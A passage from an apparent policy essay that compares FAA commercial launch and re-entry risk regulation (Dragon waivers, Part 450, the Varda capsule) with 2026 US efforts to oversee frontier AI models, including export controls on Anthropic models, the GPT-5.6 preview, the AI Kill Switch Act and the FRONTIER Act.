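On 23 July, days after OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists its main provisions:

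- Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.
- The government's response would depend on how serious the incident was.
- Developers would have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need.

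Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The Kill Switch Act would give the government something close to the FAA's power to ground a vehicle, but it would not require approval before use. It would do little about published weights, and somebody would still have to notice an incident before the government could use that power.

Rockets have carried a kill switch for decades, but it would not always have worked. Gress explained that the system for destroying a stray rocket has one part on board and one on the ground. The goal was for each part to work at least 999 times in 1,000, which means both would work together about 998 times in 1,000. On several flights during his 15 years at the office, the system would have failed for part of the flight if it had been needed. Most of the causes were on the ground, in equipment, operators' mistakes or both. An AI developer that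 tested only its shutdown software could miss similar problems with equipment or staff, such as an engineer on duty at night who lacks the authority to use it.

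## How single decisions became general rules

A waiver exempts one applicant from a rule that still applies to everyone else. The FAA waived its limit of 30 expected casualties per million missions for Dragon's first flight and continued to make exceptions afterward. In 2016 it more than tripled the limit itself.

### From 30 in a million to 200

Dragon's second flight, in 2012, was to visit the International Space Station. The risk from the 2010 launch alone had been within the limit, at 19 in a million, but the risk from this launch was far above it. Air Force safety staff calculated 98 in a million for a night launch and 121 for a day launch, and the FAA allowed up to 130 in case the figure changed on launch day. The agency had never before waived the limit for a launch, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2012).

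To reach the station, the Falcon 9 had to fly over more people than on its first two flights. Dragon also needed so much fuel for its manoeuvring tests that SpaceX had little choice of flight path. Because the rocket had flown only twice, the FAA's rules assigned it a high probability of failure.

The FAA pointed out that federal launch ranges accepted a risk of 100 in a million for the government's own launches. In 2005 the Air Force had approved a Titan rocket at between 145 and 317 in a million, and the space shuttle had routinely exceeded the limits, mainly because of the crowds who came to watch. These were fair precedents for accepting the risk. The shuttle had retired and no American vehicle could supply the space station, which was a good reason to want the flight.

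The agency also argued that any excess over 100 was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. This argument is weak, because if the estimate is 121, the true risk could be 200 as easily as 70. Accepting it would also weaken the limit, since operators could be excused for exceeding it whenever their estimates were uncertain.

SpaceX again needed a waiver of the combined limit on launch and re-entry. The FAA granted it in a single paragraph that cited its reasons from 2010, so the first Dragon waiver was already serving as a precedent.

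In 2013 SpaceX wanted to launch a larger version of the Falcon 9 from Vandenberg in California, where the main danger was breaking glass. A layer of warm air often lies above cooler air there and can reflect the shock wave of an explosion back towards the ground. The Air Force estimated that the new rocket had a nearly 50% chance of failing on each of its first two launches. According to the FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013), the chance of daytime weather in September that would keep the risk from blast within the limit of 30 in a million was "virtually zero percent". The FAA let SpaceX exceed that limit, provided that the combined risk from blast, debris and toxic gases stayed within 100 in a million. SpaceX could then expect suitable conditions about 40% of the time.

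The estimate was high because new rockets often fail, and SpaceX could improve its rocket's record only by flying it, which this waiver allowed.

The next waiver, in December 2015, let a Falcon 9 booster fly back to Cape Canaveral and land there, which no orbital rocket's booster had done before. The estimated risk was 118 in a million. Clearing visitors, journalists and other non-essential people from the base cut it to 86, of which 76 came from the ascent and the booster's return. As with Dragon in 2010, SpaceX applied only about a month before the planned launch, because it had not known it needed a waiver until the safety staff estimated the risk.

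The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) cited the 2012 waiver and the savings that reusable boosters might bring. It also cited a general limit of 100 in a million, which the agency had proposed in July 2014 but not yet adopted, so SpaceX benefited from the limit before it became a rule.

In 2016 the FAA adopted the limit of 100 in a million for everyone. Re-entry has a separate limit of the same size, so a mission to orbit and back may now expose the public to a total risk of 200 in a million, though in 1999 the agency thought a total of almost 60 in a million was too high.

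The old launch rule allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gases and blast, so a rocket at all three limits could reach 90 in a million. For a launch like that, the change was smaller than it looks. But one hazard usually accounts for most of the risk. Almost all the risk from the returning booster came from debris, and for such launches the limit more than tripled.

Starship's test flights stopped just short of orbit, so the FAA classed them as suborbital and applied a single limit of 100 to the whole flight. Flights to orbit were allowed 100 for launch and another 100 for re-entry, so in 2024 the FAA raised the limit to 200, with no more than 100 for either phase.

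The waiver made the rules more consistent, since it would be strange to halve a rocket's allowance because it stopped just short of orbit. But the FAA had justified Dragon's separate limits by the health check in orbit, and a vehicle that never reaches orbit comes down whatever anyone decides. By 2024 the agency was applying separate limits to a case its original reason did not cover.

| Decision | Expected casualties allowed per million missions |
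|---|---|
| Rules of 2000 | 30 for launch and re-entry together |
| Dragon, 2010 | 47 for launch and re-entry together |
| Falcon 9 to the space station, 2012 | 130 for launch |
| Falcon 9 from Vandenberg, 2013 | 100 for launch |
| First booster to return to Cape Canaveral, 2015 | 100 for launch |
| General limit, 2016 | 100 for launch and another 100 for re-entry |
| Starship flights just short of orbit, 2024 | 200 in total, with at most 100 for each phase |

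### Learning or loosening

A regulator can learn from flights how often a vehicle fails, but not how much risk the public ought to bear, which is what the limit sets. If the FAA had only been learning how often rockets fail, it could have kept the limit at 30 and let the risk estimates fall as rockets built up a record. When a rocket's estimated chance of failure drops from 50% to 5%, its estimated risk from failures falls to a tenth, even if the rocket is unchanged.

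By that test, the change mostly loosened the rule. The FAA had taken its limit of 30 from the Air Force, and raised it to 100 after the federal ranges had done so. Consistency was a reasonable argument, because falling debris is no more dangerous to people near Cape Canaveral when a private company owns the rocket. But the strongest reason for the individual waivers was that new rockets have no flight record. A higher limit for a vehicle's first few flights would have dealt with that, but the FAA raised the limit permanently, and for proven vehicles too.

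The industry would like to go further. In 2025 the FAA convened a committee of companies, academics and others to suggest improvements to its licensing rules. In the FAA's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), the committee urged the agency to consider higher risk limits and to keep checking that they were no stricter than necessary. It complained, fairly, that operators must now count the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas without any increase in the total risk allowed.

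The FAA had offered the committee another idea, a yearly allowance of risk for the whole industry, with each mission's limit depending on what the vehicle could do, such as how much it could carry to orbit. The members could not agree on it. The allowance would have brought back something like METEOR's annual limits, which capped the total risk regardless of the number of flights.

Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the FAA has dropped a "rolling limit" meant to reduce the risk to aircraft, as launches become more frequent. If that limit capped the risk over a period, as its name suggests, it would have been most useful when launches were frequent.

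### Part 450: choosing a method and getting it accepted

The FAA (2019) proposed Part 450 as a single set of performance-based rules for every kind of vehicle. The final version took effect in March 2021 and replaced four older parts of the regulations, which had treated expendable rockets, reusable rockets and other re-entry vehicles separately. One licence can now cover many flights, several versions of a vehicle, and more than one launch or landing site. The FAA issued only 14 of these licences in the first five years but authorised 204 operations in fiscal year 2025 alone, so most flights no longer need their own licence decision.

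An applicant has to show that it meets each requirement by some "means of compliance", meaning a method or standard that the FAA accepts. For the casualty limit, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant proposes a method for calculating where the vehicle or its debris might land and whom it might hurt. It can take the method from the FAA's published advice, borrow one from an organisation such as NASA, or develop its own.
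2. The FAA decides whether to accept the method. For this calculation and a few others, it must do so before it will accept the application.
3. The applicant enters the data for its vehicle, runs the calculation and submits the results.
4. The FAA accepts the application, and its 180 days to decide begin.

An applicant that cannot meet a requirement as written may propose another way to comply that provides an "equivalent level of safety". If it cannot do that either, it needs a waiver.

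The committee's main complaint was that the second step had grown to include much of the third. Companies reported spending months or years in consultation before the 180 days began. One operator told the FAA that it would use the agency's own published method. The FAA still made the operator complete the whole analysis, including the results, before it could apply.

Official review times leave out the consultation that comes before the review, so they understate how long an applicant waits. If a company spends a year in consultation and then gets the FAA's average review of 93 days, it has waited about 15 months, but only the last three count toward the average.

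Applicants also described a "guilty until proven innocent" attitude to new methods. The FAA's advice is officially optional, but they said that departing from it took so much time and evidence that following it was compulsory in practice. The committee also complained that few of the advisory documents contained a method that a company could simply follow. A company can reasonably want both a method that the FAA will certainly accept and a fair hearing for a better one, although the two complaints seem to conflict. METEOR's builders had the freedom to choose, but they too would have preferred specifications.

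The FAA has replied that a complete application saves time later, and that it can rarely approve one part alone because the parts depend on each other. The committee rejected the first point, though most of its evidence came from applicants, who have an interest in faster approval. The second point is harder to dismiss, because a change to the amount of propellant, for example, can alter both the chance of a failed re-entry and the damage from an explosion.

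One requirement went wrong in a more basic way. To guard against rare disasters, Part 450 gives operators three options:

- They can have a way to abort the flight safely.
- They can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than one expected casualty per 1,000 such failures.
- They can show from flight records that the vehicle is reliable enough.

According to the committee, none of these works for a returning capsule. Destroying it in the air would scatter the debris and kill any crew. The casualty option ignores how unlikely the failure is, so even a very reliable capsule can exceed its limit by passing over cities. The FAA's 2010 figure for a Dragon falling at random with its propellant on board was 23 per 1,000, which would have been 23 times the limit. The third option requires about 87,000 flights without a failure, and the FAA had licensed 54 re-entries. That many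 flights would still give only 50% confidence in the reliability the agency wants, and 95% confidence would require about 375,000.

No operator of a re-entry vehicle can meet the requirement, so each one has to ask for a waiver. The committee wanted the FAA to issue one waiver for all of them until it could rewrite the rule. That would save paperwork, and the FAA would lose little information about any particular capsule, since they all fail the requirement. But the FAA would still need some other check on rare disasters, because a limit on average casualties can easily miss them.

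### Varda: launched without permission to return

In 2023 Varda Space Industries, which makes drugs in orbit, launched a capsule to grow crystals of the HIV medicine ritonavir. The company had approval for the launch but no licence to bring the capsule back. The capsule landed in Utah on 21 February 2024, after a delay of roughly seven months, according to Popular Science's *FAA now requires reentry license to prevent spacecraft getting stuck up there* (2024). It was the first commercial spacecraft to land on American soil, something METEOR was once meant to do, also in Utah.

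Varda said that it had met every requirement for the launch. But in 2000 the FAA had rejected the "wait and see" approach of launching before reentry is approved, and for good reason. Once a capsule is in orbit, refusing it permission to reenter only means that it will come down later, perhaps out of control.

Waiting in orbit adds to the danger. Suppose each month carries a 1% chance of a fault that makes a controlled return impossible, and that every 1,000 uncontrolled falls would cause one casualty on average. Seven extra months would then add about 68 expected casualties per million missions, about two-thirds of the present limit for a re-entry.

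On 17 April 2024, eight weeks after the landing, the FAA announced that, with immediate effect, it would no longer let a re-entry vehicle launch unless its operator already had a licence for the return. Kelvin Coleman, who led the agency's space office, said it had learned "some lessons". The FAA explained that a capsule waiting for approval might run out of power and propellant, or its critical systems might fail. A capsule is built to survive re-entry, unlike an ordinary satellite, so it has a "near-guaranteed ground impact".

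This is the clearest case of learning among the changes since Dragon. The agency made a mistake that hurt nobody, recognised it and closed the gap for every later applicant. But the FAA had already written down the same lesson in 2000, so publishing it had not been enough to make the agency act on it.

### Waiting for experience with passengers

Congress took a different approach to the people on board. In 2004 it banned safety rules for them until 2012, and it has extended the ban several times, most recently to 2028. Until then, the FAA may act only against a design feature or practice that has already caused a death or serious injury on a commercial flight, or created a high risk of one.

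The case for waiting was strong in 2004. No company was carrying paying passengers to space, so the FAA would have had to guess which rules would help. Some companies planned rocket planes and others capsules, and a rule that suited one could have excluded the other. Passengers, unlike people on the ground, also choose to accept the risk.

But meaningful consent depends on good information about the risk, and the operator and its passengers may not know whether the chance of dying is one in 100 or one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 100, an operator would need about 300 flights of similar vehicles without a death.

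The deadlines also don't depend on how much anyone has learned. Congress chose dates, which it can keep moving, when it could have ended the ban after a certain number of flights and required operators to share what they had found out. After SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, accident investigators recommended a database of lessons from such events. In March 2026 the committee was still asking the FAA for a "lessons learned repository".

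SpaceShipTwo exposed another weakness in the arrangement. Despite the ban, the FAA could still protect people on the ground, but it is hard to examine how a cockpit mistake could endanger them without asking about the crew.

The best argument for the ban now is that it will soon end and the FAA can use the remaining time to collect evidence for sensible rules. Another extension would be hard to justify without a plan for collecting that evidence.

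### The changes of 2026

Every operator had to hold a Part 450 licence by 9 March 2026. The FAA announced that Blue Origin, Firefly, Rocket Lab, SpaceX and United Launch Alliance had moved their older licences to Part 450 in time. In a report dated three days after the deadline, the committee said that only one operator had done so, so the others probably finished while the committee was writing. Companies complained that the FAA had treated vehicles with long flight records almost as if they were new. If so, the agency was making little use of the experience it already had.

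Further changes followed an August 2025 executive order that directed the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider Part 450 and speed up approvals. The largest is a July 2026 proposal to waive requirements of 13 federal laws. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) lists the laws, which are mostly environmental and include the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions.

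The FAA (2026) relies on a power to waive a legal requirement that is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The agency must first consult the other departments concerned. The test doesn't cover the environment itself, so the agency could waive a requirement that protects only whales, even if it works well. A requirement that keeps pollution out of drinking water should remain in force because it protects public health.

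Dragon's waivers exempted one flight from two requirements after the FAA examined that capsule, whereas the July proposal would exempt whole classes of applicants from 13 laws before they submit applications. The agency asked the public for evidence of how these laws had reduced environmental harm, and it had received 10,153 comments by 7 August, just over a week after publication. As of early December, it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

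Other proposals deal with the safety analysis. The US Department of Transportation announced five on 6 October in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*. They would combine three analyses into one submission, let companies apply electronically and give them more room to show an equivalent level of safety. The FAA had already proposed widening that last option in 2016.

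In November came three more, which Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes. They are open for comment until 9 December:

- For a vehicle that drifts down from orbit by itself, the operator could show that it would break into pieces too small to cause multiple casualties, instead of calculating the casualties from each failure.
- An operator could switch off its ability to abort during one phase of a flight and switch it back on for a later one.
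- Applicants would calculate one average casualty figure for certain failures. Some had read the present rule as requiring two figures, and the FAA's guidance had not cleared up the confusion.

The first of these only partly answers the committee's complaint about capsules. It would not apply once a vehicle's engines had brought the low point of its orbit below 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres), so it would not help if a return went wrong late in the braking burn.

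The savings are also modest. The FAA expects the first change to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777. Industry representatives estimate that licensing costs millions of dollars per mission, much of it from the long consultation before an application. None of the main changes announced in October and November would shorten that consultation. A broader overhaul is due in 2027, according to *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026).

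Most of these proposals came from a political decision to license more flights faster, not from lessons learned from the flights. The correction of the misunderstood calculation is a modest exception, because the FAA made it after seeing applicants get the same rule wrong in different ways.

### What a regulator needs to learn from cases

A regulator learns most from a series of similar cases. As the Falcon 9 kept flying, regulators could gradually replace assumptions about new rockets with this rocket's own record. A popular AI model may handle more requests in a day than there will ever be rocket launches. But the next model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and the old record is then little help in judging the new danger. Experience with earlier models is therefore much more useful for regulating ordinary errors that recur from model to model than for anticipating a model's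 first dangerous ability.

Failures also have to be visible. Everyone concerned knew that Varda's capsule was stuck in orbit, so the FAA could hardly ignore the gap in its rules. People will notice when an AI model crashes a customer's system, but they may not notice when it helps a criminal. Regular searches of developers' records would help uncover such cases, except when people run their own copies of the model.

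The third condition is shared data. The FAA published the estimated risk and its reasons whenever it waived the limit, so later applicants could cite earlier decisions and critics could check them. It has been less successful at sharing the methods it accepts, because they often contain company secrets. The committee suggested publishing these methods without the confidential details, and promising companies that the FAA would keep accepting any method they helped publish. An AI regulator could do the same with safety arguments and test methods, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This is technically possible, but not while the government keeps its criteria secret.

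Finally, a regulator needs a fixed measure so that others can notice when its standard changes. People can debate whether the FAA was right to go from 30 in a million to 200 in a million, because both figures are public. If an AI regulator approved one model because its risk was "very low" and the next because its risk was "low", it might have relaxed its standard just as much, but nobody could measure the change.

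## Case-by-case approval of AI models in the United States

Since June 2026 the American government has in effect decided, one model at a time, when companies may release their most capable AI. Congress has not passed a licensing law for this, and the administration denies in its order that it is creating a licensing system. METEOR's reviewers also started with doubtful legal authority and no existing standard, but they published their criteria three years before they ruled on the capsule. The best-known AI decisions were an export order to one company and a request to another, and the framework that followed is still secret.

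### From a voluntary programme to a withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, including hacking. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the announcement started the process that led to the executive order of 2 June.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's third section directs security agencies to build the classified cyber benchmark and then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model is covered. The government could get access to such a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Conner. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together to find and fix software flaws. It states that nothing in the section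 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, perhaps because a company that serves the public over the internet cannot easily tell which of its users are foreigners. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

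On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only as "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

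Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the GPT-5.6 case that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Two cases are limited evidence of such a policy, but OpenAI changed its launch without receiving an order, just after seeing what could happen to a company that received one.

The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner listed questions that outsiders still could not answer, such as who may see the framework and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's safeguards before a release in 2025. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to disclose the framework (*Trump Administration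 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). As of early December, no published version appears to exist.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The administration's main concern was cybersecurity, and the Hyperdimensional essay attributes the withdrawal of Fable 5 to security fears. Cybersecurity is a good argument for a short delay. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them is most dangerous in the first weeks after release, and early access lets the government and infrastructure operators repair some of the flaws before attackers get the same tool. The delay would be useful even if the model were eventually safe to release.

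The same concern is a reason to keep the benchmark classified, since developers could train their models to do well on published tasks. It is a weaker reason to keep the whole framework secret, because an agency could publish its deadlines and grounds for refusal without revealing any test questions.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any government vetting before release. It argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. These might concern safety at first and later what a model is allowed to say. The FAA has similar power over rocket companies, but a government has more to gain by abusing power over AI models because they answer questions about politics. This danger is a good reason to limit the grounds for refusing a model and to let courts enforce those limits, but a weaker reason to deny the government any power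 of refusal.

Conner wants a lawful version of the power. In the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the secrecy. Under an unpublished framework, the government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

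The article gives no evidence that either of these hypothetical examples has happened. But by the time of the June order, the Defense Department had been fighting since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order was a safety decision, a punishment or both. A published explanation would have let experts judge whether the stated danger justified the order, though it would not have proved the government's motives.

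Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release, and notes that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Others in the industry may now hold a similar view. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that the sudden vetting made some of them long for the kind of regulation the Biden administration had favoured. This makes sense, because a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one it cannot read.

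The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that the order rules out compulsory approval but builds the benchmark that a compulsory system would need. A benchmark would settle only part of a licensing decision. A model with dangerous hacking skills might still be acceptable behind strong safeguards, and the regulator would have to decide how strong they must be.

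### The legal safeguards

| Safeguard | FAA | AI models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | Laws of 1984 and 1998 | No licensing law; export rules for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Numerical risk limits and detailed rules | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
| Deadline | 180 days | None made public |
| Written reasons | Published for each waiver | No detailed reasons made public |
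| Conditions | Listed in licence orders | For GPT-5.6, a preview limited to certain partners |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the courts | No dedicated procedure made public |

The payload veto that the METEOR office used was at least meant to protect the public from objects like METEOR. Export controls are less suited to a model's domestic release. The action against Anthropic seems to have relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether this rule covers access to a model. The model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as release. The department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but the category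 for model weights belonged to a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

An essay in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately stop any compulsory permit system that lacked a basis in law. That may be right about a formal system, but an informal one is harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order for a judge to overturn. Anthropic faced an order, but its models were available again within 19 days, and a full lawsuit usually takes much longer.

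A regulator without detailed standards needs these safeguards more than other regulators do. When a rule prescribes a figure, such as the FAA's failure probability for expendable rockets, a company can prove that it used the figure, and a court can check. When an agency judges a new kind of product on evidence specific to that product, the decision depends mostly on the judgement of a few officials. The law then has to specify what they may consider, and outsiders learn mainly from published reasons whether they considered anything else.

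Suppose the government clears one model after 12 days and holds another for two months. If a rule required safeguards to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, anyone with the test results could check whether the difference was fair. Without such a rule, people would need the government's written reasons to tell whether the second model was more dangerous or its developer had less political influence.

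Publishing the reasons for a decision also helps later applicants. The reasons published for the first Dragon waiver, for example, helped SpaceX in 2012. If the government cleared GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had added a particular safeguard, the next developer would benefit from knowing which one.

Delay does more harm in AI than in spacecraft licensing. If a new model leads its competitors for three months, the 12 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its reported clearance used up 13% of that time, and Anthropic's 19 days used up 21%. The FAA's 180 days would outlast the lead. The 30 days in the June order limit how early the government can look at a model, but do not limit how long it can take to decide. A deadline of a few weeks would be reasonable if reviewers could pause it when evidence was missing.

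Conditions also need an end date, such as the expiry date in Dragon 2's licence order. OpenAI knew that it had to start with a small group, but Altman could not tell customers when general release would come, only that the company was working towards it as fast as it could.

### The FRONTIER Act: who is covered

On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act in the House, with four co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

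| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
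| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier |

The spending threshold for large developers resembles the one that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, though they would have counted only a single year's spending. The bill also keeps the computing threshold that they criticised. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover a company that built only such models.

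### The developer's framework and the verifier

The bill would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, a term it defines much as California's SB 53 does. The developer would choose its own risk thresholds and explain how it tests models against them, secures model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result.

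Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that it had happened. Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

The framework could be weak even if the company followed it perfectly. The bill would therefore require the very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It would see unredacted records, speak to staff and report at least every six months. If an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to say so within a week.

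A verifier would be in a stronger position than METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's survey, because it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not veto it. But the company would still choose the verifier. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This matters because the bill otherwise gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

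This process would take time. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and existing very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules were due, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one, and the first report might come six months later.

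### Benefits against risks

The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is very different from the FAA's. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $60 billion and a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so on the simplest reading of the standard, the model would pass.

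A more useful model could therefore be acceptable despite being more dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because a model that helped to cure a common disease would save lives as well as risk them. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The bill's test has no separate safety requirement like the one for Dragon's waivers, and developers are likely to overestimate the benefits of their own products.

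### The emergency power

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover training and internal use as well as release, and would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
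2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.
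5. The developer can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders, redacted where necessary. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by renaming a slightly altered copy. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

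This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would cover any action with that "purpose or effect", which might include a request like the one to OpenAI. An administration could still try to avoid the procedure by citing other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

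The new procedure might not have changed much for Anthropic in June. Its models were unavailable for 19 days, and a provisional order can last more than twice that long, with court review only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have had to explain the order to Anthropic and Congress, but not to publish the reasons. A provisional order would at least have had a fixed time limit, which would have helped Anthropic tell its customers what to expect.

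### No approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would not require anyone to approve a model before its release. A developer would publish its report before or at the same time as the model. Large developers would need a current registration to develop or operate frontier models, but they would get it by paying a fee and submitting names, addresses and owners. The bill would give the Under Secretary no power to reject a registration because a model is unsafe.

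A law like the FRONTIER Act would reverse the FAA's burden of proof. SpaceX had to satisfy the agency before Dragon could fly, and a recalculated risk of 47 in a million led the company to request a waiver. Under such a law, SpaceX could have published its own figure of 21 in a million and launched. The government could have stopped the launch only by finding an imminent catastrophe, and a risk of 47 in a million falls far short of that standard.

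The bill's approach avoids routine delay and leaves the government less room to hold a model back for political reasons. But the public then depends on the government noticing a danger in time, which is most worrying when a model's weights are published.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises both this restriction and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. An employee could use the bill's confidential channel for the public to report safety incidents, but a company can break its framework for months without causing an incident. Other safety advocates were more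 supportive. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further improvements.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's alternative

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department any information it requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

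Government experts would therefore test the model themselves, with much better access than a published report gives. This is closer to the METEOR office's separate analyses than anything in the FRONTIER Act is. Although the bill makes taking part in the programme a condition of release, it sets no standard that a model must meet. This is like requiring SpaceX to let the FAA recalculate Dragon's risk without requiring the result to be below 30 in a million. A developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it, although the results would put officials and the company under heavy pressure to act.

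Under the bill, the department would use the programme's results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A year is short compared with the eight years that passed between METEOR's criteria and the FAA's first general re-entry rules. But a testing office could examine several frontier models in that year, whereas METEOR's reviewers had only one capsule, which never reached orbit.

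Together the two bills contain most of what a lawful approval system would need. The Senate bill ties government testing to deployment, and the House bill provides for written findings, time limits and court review. Neither bill gives an agency a published safety standard that a model must meet before release.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and the Senate bill appears not to have left committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred its bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pushed in August for a September committee session to amend the House bill. He wanted to add language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. Saxena (2026)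 reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The details of the FRONTIER Act may still change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. On the same day Sara Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline for separate bipartisan legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).
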